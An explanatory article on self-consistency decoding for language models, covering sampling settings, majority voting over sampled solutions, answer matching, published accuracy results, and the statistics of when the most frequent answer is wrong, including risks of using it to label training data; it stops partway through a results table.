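# Self-consistency decoding and the use of agreement to filter generated training data

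## How language models produce answers and why one sample can mislead

Self-consistency decoding is a way of getting more reliable answers from a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A program asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the output, and returns the most common final answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. Developers also use the share of answers that agree as a rough confidence score when deciding which machine-written questions, solutions and factual statements to keep as training material. Both uses assume that an answer the model reaches repeatedly is more likely to be correct than one it reaches once.

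### Tokens and decoding

A language model handles text in tokens, which are short pieces such as words, parts of words or single characters. For Claude models a token comes to about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole output is therefore a product, in which each token's probability depends on all the tokens before it:

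P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a separate decoding rule picks one. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so in principle each question has one fixed output. Sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same question can produce different outputs.

The rest of this section uses this example problem. A school buys 6 boxes of 24 pencils. The teachers keep 18 and share the rest equally among 9 classes. How many pencils does each class get? The answer is 14. Suppose a model has worked out that the school has 144 pencils and has begun its next sentence with "144", and that the next token can only be "minus" (probability 0.6), "divided" (0.3) or "plus" (0.1). Developers can use three common settings to change how the model draws the next token.

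| Setting | "minus" | "divided" | "plus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling (temperature 1) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Top-k with k = 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Top-p with p = 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities. The model gives each token i a raw score uᵢ, and the program converts the scores into probabilities with exp(uᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/T), where T is the temperature. This is the same as raising each token's probability at T = 1 to the power 1/T, then rescaling so that the results add up to 1. At T = 0.5 the probabilities are squared before rescaling, and the probability of "plus" falls nearly to zero. As T approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding.

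Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and discards the others. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The two give the same result in the table only because of the numbers chosen. If the three probabilities were 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, top-p at 0.8 would keep all three tokens, since the first two add up to only 0.75. If the first token had a probability of 0.9, top-p would keep only that token. Top-k with k = 2 would keep two tokens in every case. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) proposed top-p in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* to cut off the tens of thousands of unlikely tokens in a real vocabulary, which together are sampled often enough to derail a long text.

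On questions with one right answer, small reasoning models often do worse with greedy decoding than with sampling. *Beyond Sharpening* (2026) reports that one such model had an accuracy of 0.617 under greedy decoding and 0.733 at temperature 0.6, while another had 0.127 and 0.315. The greedy scores are lower because greedy outputs easily fall into repetition or run into the length limit. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, counted an output as looping if some run of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. By that measure, the small open model OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its greedy outputs on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard high-school contest. A higher temperature mostly removed the loops, but the outputs were still longer than necessary.

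Greedy output is also not quite as fixed as the definition implies. Rounding differs slightly with the hardware and with how many requests a server handles together, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first. *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* reports that the accuracy of five commercially hosted models varied by up to 15% across ten runs, even at settings meant to remove all randomness.

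Some current models do not always let developers choose the sampling settings. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6*, requests that let a GPT-6 model reason must leave out temperature and top-p, and reasoning cannot be switched off on GPT-6 Astra. With reasoning on, a developer can still ask the same question many times but cannot set how much the answers vary.

### The reasoning and the final answer

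In the pencil problem, the model wrote out its working before it answered. Early language models did not do this reliably unless the prompt led them to. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) placed eight examples with worked steps before each question, and the models continued in the same style. One test question concerned a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples lacked worked steps. When the examples included them, it wrote out the subtraction and addition and arrived at 9. Later work found that the instruction "Let's think step by step" alone could have a similar effect, as *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) recounts. Developers now train models to write out their working. Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, always has reasoning on, according to Anthropic's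 *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*.

The order of the reasoning and the answer matters. When Wei and colleagues had a model give its answer before its reasoning, accuracy was about the same as with no reasoning at all. The result was similar when the model wrote a row of dots in place of the steps. The gain seems to come from the written steps, which the model can draw on when it reaches the answer.

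A sampled solution consists of the reasoning and the final answer, which here is 14. A program can easily compare final answers, but reasoning is harder to compare because two sound solutions may have almost no sentences in common. The final answer is also an imperfect guide to whether the reasoning is sound. Wei and colleagues read 50 solutions with correct final answers and found two that were correct by coincidence. Of 50 solutions with wrong final answers, 46% were almost correct, apart from a calculation error, a mixed-up symbol or one missing step.

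### How one slip spoils a solution

A language model chooses each token based on the tokens before it and does not erase any, so it can only correct a mistake in later text. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and each has a 95% chance of being right. If no later step repairs an earlier error, the whole solution is right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

Sometimes a single token determines the answer. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, give the example of asking who the British head of state is. The answer will be Queen Elizabeth if the reasoning puts the current year at 2021, and King Charles if it puts it at 2024. To find such tokens, they took an output of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and sampled many new continuations at each position. In one trivia question, the most common final answer was the correct one, the actress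 Robin Tunney, until token 34, after which it changed abruptly to the incorrect Mia Sara. The original output was generated by greedy decoding, so choosing the most probable next token had led away from the answer the model would otherwise have given most often.

*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) describes a similar case from school mathematics. After a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, wrote "There are 4 friends", its most probable next token was a comma, and the solution that followed left out the birthday host. The word "invited", the model's second or third choice at that point, led to a correct solution that counted the host. The paper gives three such cases as illustrations, which show that this happens but not how often.

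In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split one small model's solutions to competition problems into steps and had a stronger model judge each step, with human checks. Over 85% of the points where valid reasoning turned invalid were in the first 30% of the solution. The later steps usually followed coherently from the mistake. This makes a wrong solution hard to spot from its style, since most of its steps may be fine given what came before.

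It is less certain whether models notice and repair such errors. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, took a model's own correct write-up of an AIME problem, removed the sentences that gave the answer outright and placed the rest at the start of the reasoning. In a second version, they shifted the remaining mentions of the answer by 1 or 10. This shift lowered accuracy from 94.8% to 28.5% for one open model and from 71.4% to 37.0% for another. By contrast, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, inserted wrong steps, invented facts and noise into the reasoning of nine open models, and the models still reached the right answer in most cases.

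The difference in problems probably explains part of this. Von Recum and colleagues kept only problems that all nine models had already solved, so they measured repair on questions that were fairly easy for the models. They also found that larger models recovered better, which suggests that today's leading models repair more errors than the small ones in either experiment. Even in their experiment, though, early errors did more harm than later ones.

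When a solution fails, sampling again takes less effort than repairing it. Zhu and colleagues went back to the last valid step before an error and sampled new continuations. In more than 20% of the failed solutions, at least one of these reached the correct answer. The model had been able to solve those problems but had made an error in the original sample.

### Five samples and a vote

Suppose, then, that a program asks for the pencil problem five times and gets these solutions.

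| Sample | Reasoning | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 × 24 = 144; 144 − 18 = 126; 126 ÷ 9 = 14 | 14 |
| 2 | 144 ÷ 9 = 16 per class; the teachers' 18 cost each class 2; 16 − 2 = 14 | 14 |
| 3 | 144 ÷ 9 = 16 | 16 |
| 4 | The 18 come out of one box and leave 6; five full boxes hold 120; 126 ÷ 9 = 14 | 14 |
| 5 | 24 − 18 = 6 left in each box; 6 × 6 = 36; 36 ÷ 9 = 4 | 4 |

Someone who saw only sample 3 would get a wrong answer, even though its arithmetic is correct. Its first line is the same as sample 2's, but it never subtracts the teachers' share, as sample 2 does. With all five samples, the program can take a vote. The majority answer is the most frequent final answer, here 14. The agreement rate is the share of samples that give it, here three out of five, or 60%. "Majority" is used slightly loosely, because an answer with two votes out of five would also win if the other three samples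 all gave different answers.

The program never uses the correct answer, so the method is useful when nobody has one, but the vote can also return a wrong answer. If three samples had left out the teachers' pencils as sample 3 did, the vote would have returned 16 with the same agreement rate of 60%. A wrong answer that wins the vote is a false majority, and how often this happens depends on the model and the question.

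### Training on generated answers

A wrong answer to one user does limited damage, but it can do more if it becomes training data, which can happen in several ways.

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model on additional text, by raising the probability it gives to each token of that text. The text may itself come from a model. OpenThinker3-1.5B, for example, was trained on solutions from a larger model, QwQ-32B.

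A pseudo-label is a model's answer that developers treat as correct during training. It replaces a ground-truth answer, which is a known correct answer from a person, a textbook or a reliable checker. If nobody had solved the pencil problem, developers could use 14, the answer that won the vote, as its pseudo-label.

Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one better and one worse, and makes the better response more probable relative to the worse one. People can rank the responses, but if the question has a definite answer, a program can rank them instead. For instance, it can rank sample 1 above sample 3 because only sample 1's final answer matches the label.

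In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions during training, and a program or another model gives each one a numerical reward. Training then makes highly rewarded outputs more probable. For math problems, the reward is often 1 if the final answer matches the known answer and 0 otherwise.

None of these procedures can check an answer against anything but the data or the reward. If 16 is recorded as the correct answer to the pencil problem, fine-tuning teaches the model to leave out the teachers' share. In preference training, the faulty solution is marked as the better of the pair, so the correct one becomes less probable. In reinforcement learning, the faulty solution earns the reward, so the model produces it more often in the next round, where it is rewarded again. Scattered mistakes may partly cancel out over a large dataset, but training is designed to pick up patterns,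 including mistakes that recur in the same form.

A student model may also add its own errors to whatever it learns from its teacher. In tests by Pipis and colleagues, QwQ-32B looped in only 4% of its greedy outputs, while the small model trained on its solutions looped in 30%.

Developers who know the correct answer can compare it with sample 3's final answer and throw the sample out. Questions written by a model usually don't come with a known answer, but developers can still measure the agreement rate just by drawing more samples.

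## Sampling many solutions and taking the most frequent answer

The vote on the pencil problem was a small example of self-consistency. Wang and colleagues designed the method to replace greedy decoding when a model reasons before it answers. It needs no further training, second model or human labels. A program prompts the model, samples several solutions and extracts the final answer from each. It then groups answers that mean the same thing, counts the answers in each group and picks the most frequent, breaking any tie.

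### Sampling and counting

In the 2022 experiments, the prompt for an arithmetic question began with the eight worked examples that Wei and colleagues had written. Each example ended with "The answer is" and a number, so the model usually ended its own solutions the same way. The program ran the same prompt m times. The model did not see its earlier attempts, so the samples were independent.

The temperature has to be above 0, since otherwise the vote returns the greedy answer. A higher temperature gives more variety but also more mistakes in each sample. Wang and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5 for two of their models and 0.7 for the other two, and for three of the four they sampled only from the 40 most probable tokens. When they varied these settings on one model, the gain from voting changed little. Recent experiments use similar values. For example, Ma and Zhang (2026) sampled reasoning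 models at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95 in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*

Written as a formula, the majority answer is

â = argmaxₐ Σᵢ₌₁ᵐ 1(aᵢ = a)

Here aᵢ is the final answer of sample i, and 1(aᵢ = a) equals 1 if that answer is a and 0 otherwise. The sum is the number of votes for a, and argmax returns the answer with the most votes. The five answers to the pencil problem were 14, 14, 16, 14 and 4, so 14 gets three votes, while 16 and 4 get one each.

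### Extracting and matching answers

The formula works only if a program can tell whether two answers are equal. Suppose the question is how likely a fair die is to show an even number, and five samples end in 1/2, 0.5, 50%, 1/3 and 1/3. The first three are correct, and the last two are wrong because 6 was left out of the even numbers. A program that compares the answers as text would still choose 1/3, because it would count 1/2, 0.5 and 50% as three different answers.

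| How the program compares answers | Votes | Majority answer | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| As text | 1/2: 1; 0.5: 1; 50%: 1; 1/3: 2 | 1/3 | 40% |
| As values | 1/2: 3; 1/3: 2 | 1/2 | 60% |

Three correct solutions can lose the vote to two wrong ones that agree if the correct ones write the same number in three different ways. Even when such a split doesn't change the winner, it lowers the agreement rate, which matters if developers use that rate to filter data. Matching can also be too loose. A program that rounds to one decimal place would merge 1/3 with 0.3, and one that deletes percent signs would turn 50% into 50. Contests such as AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, avoid most of these problems.

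Wang and colleagues used a simple parser that took the first number after "The answer is" for arithmetic questions and all the text after those words for commonsense questions. The arithmetic rule works if the model keeps to the format, but it would extract 9 from "The answer is that 9 classes get 14 pencils each". Developers now often have the model put its answer in a marked box. *Magistral* (2025), the French company Mistral's report on its first reasoning models, describes a program that reads the last box in a solution and uses several parsers and the algebra software SymPy to recognise equivalent expressions. Mistral used the program during training to compare each answer with a known correct one, but the same method can compare sampled answers with each other.

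A language model can also match equivalent answers. In *Enhancing Reasoning Accuracy in Large Language Models During Inference Time* (2026), one model extracted the final answers and another picked the most consistent one, treating "2" and "two" as the same. Accuracy was 64.9% with six samples, compared with 56.2% with greedy decoding. Because the second model replaced the vote count, it could choose an answer for reasons other than how often it appeared.

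Some samples have no usable answer, perhaps because the model reached the length limit. Ma and Zhang treated such samples as abstentions. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, discarded responses that matched none of the options on a multiple-choice test. Before this cleaning, one model appeared to give 20 different answers to questions with four options. Abstentions also make the agreement rate ambiguous. If six of eight samples agree and the other two are unusable, the rate is 75% of all samples but 100% of the usable ones.

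### Breaking ties

The formula does not specify how to break a tie. If two samples give 14, two give 16 and one gives 4, then 14 and 16 both have the largest sum. The program can choose between them at random, keep the one that came first or draw another sample. Keeping the first is as good as choosing at random if the program numbers the samples when it requests them, but it favours short solutions if the program numbers them as they finish. The rule must not use the correct answer, and an evaluator who counts every tie that includes the correct answer as a success will overstate the accuracy of the vote.

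Ties matter most in small votes. With two samples, every disagreement is a tie. If p is the single-sample accuracy on a question and the program breaks ties at random, the chance of a correct result is

p² + ½ × 2p(1 − p) = p

so the second sample adds nothing. With three usable samples, a tie occurs only if all three answers differ.

### Why counting answers sums over the reasoning

A model can reach 14 by many routes. The probability that a sampled solution ends in answer a is the total probability of all the solutions that end in a:

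P(a | question) = Σᵣ P(r, a | question)

where r is the text of the reasoning. Statisticians call this marginalising over r. No program could list every possible text, but sampling makes that unnecessary. Each solution turns up with its own probability, so the share of samples that end in a is an estimate of the whole sum.

Taking the most frequent answer can give a different result from taking the single most probable solution. Suppose the correct answer is 14, and one short solution ending in 16 has a probability of 0.20, while five different solutions ending in 14 have 0.10 each. The most probable solution is wrong, but 14 has a total probability of 0.50 and will usually be the most frequent answer among the samples. The same can happen with real solutions, which are much longer and each have a tiny probability.

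Wang and colleagues give an example from Google's PaLM-540B. A cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far apart the stops are. The greedy solution subtracted only the 20 miles and got 40. One sampled solution subtracted both distances from 60, and another placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Both got the correct answer, 25, so the vote counted them together even though their reasoning differed.

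Only the final answers are counted, so errors in a solution's reasoning don't reduce its weight. For example, one question was whether Albany, Georgia, is the most populous Albany in the United States. One sampled solution correctly answered no because Albany, New York, is larger, and it was counted in full even though the two population figures it relied on were not exactly right.

### The 2022 results

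Wang and colleagues tested four language models, one in two versions. They sampled 40 solutions per question, repeated the experiment ten times and compared the average accuracy with that of greedy decoding. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, and StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning from general knowledge. In the names UL2-20B, LaMDA-137B and PaLM-540B, the number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values a model learns in training.

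| Model | GSM8K, greedy | GSM8K, vote | StrategyQA, greedy | StrategyQA, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2-20B | 4.1% | 7.3% | 53.3% | 54.9% |
| LaMDA-137B | 17.1% | 27.7% | 65.4% | 67.8% |
| GPT-3, code-davinci-001 | 14.6% | 23.4% | 56.7% | 61.7% |
| PaLM-540B | 56.5% | 74.4% | 75.3% | 81.6% |
| GPT-3, code-davinci-002 | 60.1% | 78.0% | 73.4% | 79.8% |

PaLM-540B's rise from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K attracted the most attention. The best earlier result was 55%, from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on thousands of examples and paired with a verifier, a separate model that scores whether a solution is correct. PaLM-540B used neither fine-tuning on such examples nor a verifier.

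UL2-20B, the smallest model, gained the least on arithmetic, about 3 to 7 percentage points depending on the test. Voting can select a correct answer only if the model samples one, and UL2-20B rarely did. When asked to join the last letters of four words, it scored 0% both with greedy decoding and with a vote over 40 samples.

Voting also helped on some tasks where written reasoning had lowered accuracy. On e-SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM-540B scored 85.8% when it answered directly, 81.0% when it reasoned first with greedy decoding, and 88.4% with reasoning and a vote. Accuracy generally rose with the number of samples up to 40, but Wang and colleagues suggest starting with 5 or 10, which bring most of the gain.

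### Weighting votes by probability

The model also assigns each solution a probability, and Wang and colleagues tried several ways of using these probabilities instead of giving every sample one vote. Suppose the five solutions to the pencil problem are 40, 60, 20, 60 and 40 tokens long, with typical probabilities per token of 0.90, 0.88, 0.91, 0.86 and 0.89. The table applies five scoring rules to these invented numbers and gives PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K with each rule.

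| Score of an answer | 14 | 16 | 4 | PaLM-540B on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of votes | 3 | 1 | 1 | 74.4% |
| Sum of length-normalised probabilities | 2.64 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 74.1% |
| Sum of unnormalised probabilities | 0.015 | 0.152 | 0.009 | 59.9% |
| Average of unnormalised probabilities | 0.005 | 0.152 | 0.009 | 56.3% |
| Average of length-normalised probabilities | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 22.1% |

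The unnormalised probability of a solution is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks with every token. The 20-token solution therefore outweighs the other four together, and the weighted vote selects the wrong answer, 16. Weighting by this probability also counts it twice, because a probable solution already appears more often among the samples. The expected score of an answer is proportional to Σᵣ P(r, a)² instead of Σᵣ P(r, a), which moves the rule closer to picking the single most probable text. Its accuracy is 59.9%, close to the 56.5% of greedy decoding.

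Length normalisation takes the geometric mean of the token probabilities. For a solution of K tokens t₁ … t_K this is

exp((1/K) Σₖ log P(tₖ | question, t₁ … tₖ₋₁))

Wang and colleagues found that these probabilities were nearly the same for all the solutions to a question. Adding them up is therefore almost the same as counting the solutions, and the two rules have almost the same accuracy. The similarity also means that the probabilities did little to separate correct solutions from wrong ones.

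The normalised average is far worse because dividing by the number of votes removes the effect of how many samples agree. An answer with 30 votes gets an average close to the typical value, while an answer with one vote can easily lie above it by chance. If several of the answers in 40 samples appear only once, one of them will often win. Later methods weight votes by other signals, but the plain count remains the usual baseline.

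### Comparisons with other ways of using many outputs

Self-consistency uses more computation than greedy decoding, so Wang and colleagues also compared it with other methods that generate many outputs.

Beam search builds several outputs in parallel and at each step keeps the partial texts with the highest total probability. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, UL2-20B's score fell from 23.6% with one beam (greedy decoding) to 19.3% with five and 16.1% with ten. A vote among the ten beams scored 21.2%, and a vote among ten random samples scored 25.3%. Beams tend to be near-copies of each other, so they often repeat the same mistake. The evidence from the other test, MultiArith, is weaker because all the scores were between about 9% and 12%, and plain beam search was slightly ahead with five outputs.

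Another option is to sample many solutions, rank them by probability, and return the answer from the top one. With GPT-3 code-davinci-001, this improved on greedy decoding, but by much less than voting did with the same number of samples.

Researchers can also vary the prompt and decode each version greedily. On GSM8K, LaMDA-137B scored 17.1% with one prompt, 18.6% with a vote over three sets of examples, and 19.2% with a vote over 40 orderings of the same examples. A vote over 40 random samples from one prompt scored 27.7%. Reordering the examples seems to leave the model making many of the same errors, whereas sampling can change the reasoning at any token. Combining the two methods made little difference. With PaLM-540B, sampling scored 74.4% with one prompt, 75.4% with 40 sets of examples, and 73.8% with 40 orderings.

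Variety is useful only if the extra solutions are good enough. Wang and colleagues combined different models by having each vote with one greedy answer. PaLM-540B and LaMDA-137B together scored 36.9%, well below PaLM's 56.5% alone. That is close to the 36.8% expected with two voters and random tie-breaking, which is the average of their individual accuracies. Adding GPT-3 code-davinci-001 as a third voter lowered the score to 33.3%, since the two weak models could outvote the strong one.

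### Voting with current reasoning models

Models have since become much more accurate in a single attempt. *Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning* (Parascandolo, Sangineto and colleagues, 2026) reports that the small open model LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct scores 82.8% on 500 GSM8K questions with greedy decoding. PaLM-540B, which has about 70 times as many parameters, scored lower even with 40 votes. Voting over ten answers still raised LLaMA's score to 89.6%, but it made almost no difference for another small model, OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, which went from 84.2% to 85.0%.

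Developers of reasoning models often report both the average accuracy of one sample (pass@1) and the accuracy of a vote (maj@64 or cons@64 for 64 samples). DeepSeek used a vote of 64 samples on AIME 2024 in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and Mistral did the same for its models. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured votes of 512 samples on open models. The table adds Althoubi's results with eight samples. HMMT is a hard student mathematics tournament, GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, and MATH-500 has 500 competition problems that are mostly easier than AIME. The last column is the share of single-sample errors that the vote removed, (vote − single) / (100% − single).

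| Model and test | Samples | Single | Vote | Errors removed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magistral Medium, AIME 2024 | 64 | 73.6% | 90.0% | 62% | *Magistral* |
| Magistral Medium, AIME 2025 | 64 | 64.9% | 83.3% | 52% | *Magistral* |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 512 | 91.8% | 97.0% | 63% | Fu and colleagues |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 512 | 78.9% | 92.9% | 66% | Fu and colleagues |
| Qwen3-32B, GPQA Diamond | 512 | 68.9% | 72.2% | 11% | Fu and colleagues |
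| Qwen3-32B, MATH-500 | 8 | 95.8% | 97.0% | 29% | Althoubi |

Voting still helps reasoning models. The gain in percentage points must shrink as single-sample accuracy approaches 100%, but the share of errors removed can stay high. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, gained only 5.2 points on AIME 2025 because it was already within 8.2 points of a perfect score. The low figure for GPQA Diamond shows that single-sample accuracy is not the only factor. Qwen3-32B had plenty of room to improve there, but most of its errors remained even with 512 samples.

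Althoubi makes the same point by comparing four reasoning models with four that answered without extended reasoning. On MATH-500, a vote of eight removed about 25% of the errors in both groups. The reasoning models gained fewer points (1.1 against 3.5) because they started with fewer errors, so the smaller gain doesn't show that reasoning made voting less useful. On AIME and GPQA Diamond, where the reasoning models had more room to improve, they gained more than the others (9.2 points against 4.7, and 5.3 against 3.5).

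Training that raises single-sample accuracy does not always raise majority-vote accuracy. Mistral fine-tuned a 24-billion-parameter model on solutions from Magistral Medium, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. The second stage raised single-sample accuracy on AIME 2024 from 65.4% to 70.7%, but majority-vote accuracy with 64 samples fell from 90.0% to 83.3%. On AIME 2025, single-sample accuracy rose from 55.6% to 62.8%, while majority-vote accuracy stayed at 76.7%. Each contest year has only 30 questions, so the fall on AIME 2024 amounts to two questions and may be chance. The reinforcement learning may mostly have made the model more reliable on questions where its majority answer was already correct.

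Voting over only a few samples can also help. Parascandolo and colleagues report that voting over four samples raised the average accuracy of three reasoning models on AIME and GPQA Diamond from 64.5% to 71.8%. The 64.5% baseline used greedy decoding, which often makes reasoning models loop, so some of the 7.3-point gain may come from switching to sampling rather than from voting.

When a model already solves nearly every problem, extra samples have little room to improve its accuracy. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on MATH-500, where it scored 98% with one sample, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15, at about 15 times the cost of one. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained 0.4 points from 20 samples on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, and its accuracy on MATH-500 fell slightly beyond 15 samples. Loo concludes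 that extra samples can add noise on problems a model already solves. The evidence for this is weak. Flash-Lite answered only 250 questions, so 0.4 points is a single question, and a second model read the solutions and chose the answer, so the errors could have come from that model instead of the samples.

The computation that voting requires is a stronger objection. Fu and colleagues calculate that raising Qwen3-8B from 68% to 82% on AIME 2025 took 511 extra samples per question and 100 million extra tokens. Althoubi's data also allow a comparison between voting and longer reasoning, because developers can switch reasoning on or off in the Qwen3 models without changing anything else. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B without extended reasoning scored 89.4% with a vote of eight, which took about 9,600 tokens per question. With reasoning on, one sample scored 94.8% and took about 5,300 tokens. Qwen3-32B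 was also more accurate with one long solution than with a vote among eight short ones, and it used fewer tokens.

Using a better model can also raise accuracy more than adding samples. Ma and Zhang tested three open reasoning models on 150 questions from mathematics contests held in 2025 and 2026. The weakest, an 8-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, scored 69.6% with 16 samples, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 78.0% with only eight. The strongest, Qwen3-30B, scored 84.0% with eight samples, and doubling them to 16 raised that only to 84.2%.

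All these models are weaker than the best ones available in late 2026. Today's leading models probably make so few errors on the older contests that voting would correct almost nothing. On harder problems, the benefit of voting will depend on the kind of errors that remain. When the majority answer was wrong in Ma and Zhang's tests, the correct answer was among the 16 samples only 43% of the time. In the other cases, no method of choosing among the samples could have found it.

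Voting can improve average accuracy without helping on every question. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports tests of two small models on all 198 GPQA Diamond questions. Voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other.

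## When the most frequent answer is the correct one

Voting can lower the chance of a correct answer because extra samples bring the result closer to the model's most probable answer, which may be wrong. The effect is easiest to calculate for a question with only two possible answers. Suppose each sample is correct with probability p, independently of the others, and the program draws an odd number of samples, m. The vote is right if more than half of the samples are correct, which has the probability

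Σₖ C(m, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᵐ⁻ᵏ, with k running from (m + 1)/2 to m

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of m. With p = 0.6 and five samples, the terms for three, four and five correct samples are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, so the vote is right 68% of the time. With 25 samples the figure is 85%. If p is 0.4, the same sum gives 32% with five samples and 15% with 25.

Most questions have more than two possible answers, so the correct one can win with far less than half of the votes, depending on how the model's mistakes are distributed. The table gives the chance that the vote is right in four cases, with ties broken at random.

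| Samples | Correct 0.6, wrong 0.4 | Correct 0.4, wrong 0.6 | Correct 0.3, seven wrong answers at 0.1 each | Correct 0.3, one wrong answer at 0.4, three at 0.1 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% | 43% | 33% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% | 81% | 27% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | over 99% | 11% |

The last two columns have the same single-sample accuracy, but large votes raise accuracy in the first of them and lower it in the second. In the last column, accuracy rises slightly before it falls. A vote of five already makes the rare answers less likely to win, which helps both leading answers, but telling 0.4 from 0.3 reliably takes a much larger vote. A developer who tried only five samples on questions like those in the last column would conclude that voting helps.

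Taking more samples reliably improves accuracy only where the correct answer is the most probable one, although the usual account, as in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is that accuracy "improves monotonically" with the number of samples. The same work notes that the correct answer can win the vote even when single-sample accuracy is 0.3, provided the wrong answers are diverse, which matches the third case in the table. Even average accuracy over a whole test can fall as samples are added. Suppose every question has two possible answers, and the model's single-sample accuracy is 0.8 on 60% of the questions and 0.4 on the rest. Average accuracy is 64% with one sample, 69% with five and 66% with 25, and it then falls towards 60%. This happens because accuracy on the easier questions soon approaches 100%, while accuracy on the harder ones keeps falling. Chen and colleagues described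 this rise and fall in 2024, according to *When Self-Consistency Backfires*.

### The two sources of error

A vote can be wrong because the model favours a wrong answer, or because the samples happened to favour an answer that the model does not. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two for questions with two possible answers. Let B be 1 if the model's most probable answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let V be the chance that a vote of m samples returns something other than the most probable answer. The chance that the vote is wrong is then

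U = B + (1 − 2B)V

If B is 0, this reduces to V, and more samples reduce the error. If B is 1, it becomes 1 − V, and the vote is right only when the draw is unrepresentative. Such draws account for the 32% at p = 0.4 with five samples. More samples make these lucky draws rarer.

The 2026 analysis also gives an upper limit on V:

V ≤ exp(−2m|p − ½|²)

If p is above ½, the vote can miss the most probable answer only if the share of correct samples is ½ or less, which is at least p − ½ below its expected value. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of m independent values between 0 and 1 falls short of its expected value by t or more with probability at most exp(−2mt²), and here t is p − ½. The same argument works for p below ½ with the inequalities reversed.

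The limit is loose compared with the exact binomial figures for p = 0.6. The figures for p = 0.4 are the same.

| Samples | Exact V | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31.7% | 90.5% |
| 25 | 15.4% | 60.7% |
| 101 | 2.1% | 13.3% |

A developer who relied on the formula to get V below 5% would draw 150 samples, although fewer than 70 are enough. The formula's limit is even further off in relative terms when the model gives one answer much more often than any other. With p = 0.9 and five samples, the limit is 20%, while the exact figure is 0.9%. The formula is more useful for showing that halving the distance between p and ½ roughly quadruples the number of samples required.

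With more than two answers, how quickly the vote settles depends on the gap between the two most probable ones. If the leading answer is more probable than a given rival by Δ, the same inequality limits the chance that the rival ties or beats it to exp(−mΔ²/2). In the earlier table, the correct answer with probability 0.3 led each rival by 0.2. The wrong answer with probability 0.4 led the correct one by only 0.1, so that vote took much longer to settle.

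Repeated sampling can give a good estimate of V but does not directly measure B. If 60 of 64 samples agree, a second batch of 64 would almost certainly produce the same majority answer, so V is close to zero whether or not that answer is right. For this reason, Wang, Wang and colleagues use the agreement rate only to measure how stable the vote is, and they say that in general nobody can detect a wrong most-probable answer without outside information.

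### Voting on hard science questions

The calculations above use known probabilities, but for a real model researchers have to estimate them from many samples. For the GPQA Diamond tests in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Utkarsh Bahuguna drew at least 64 samples per question from each of the two small models, then drew many subsets of these samples to estimate how accurate a vote of a given size would be on each question.

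| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
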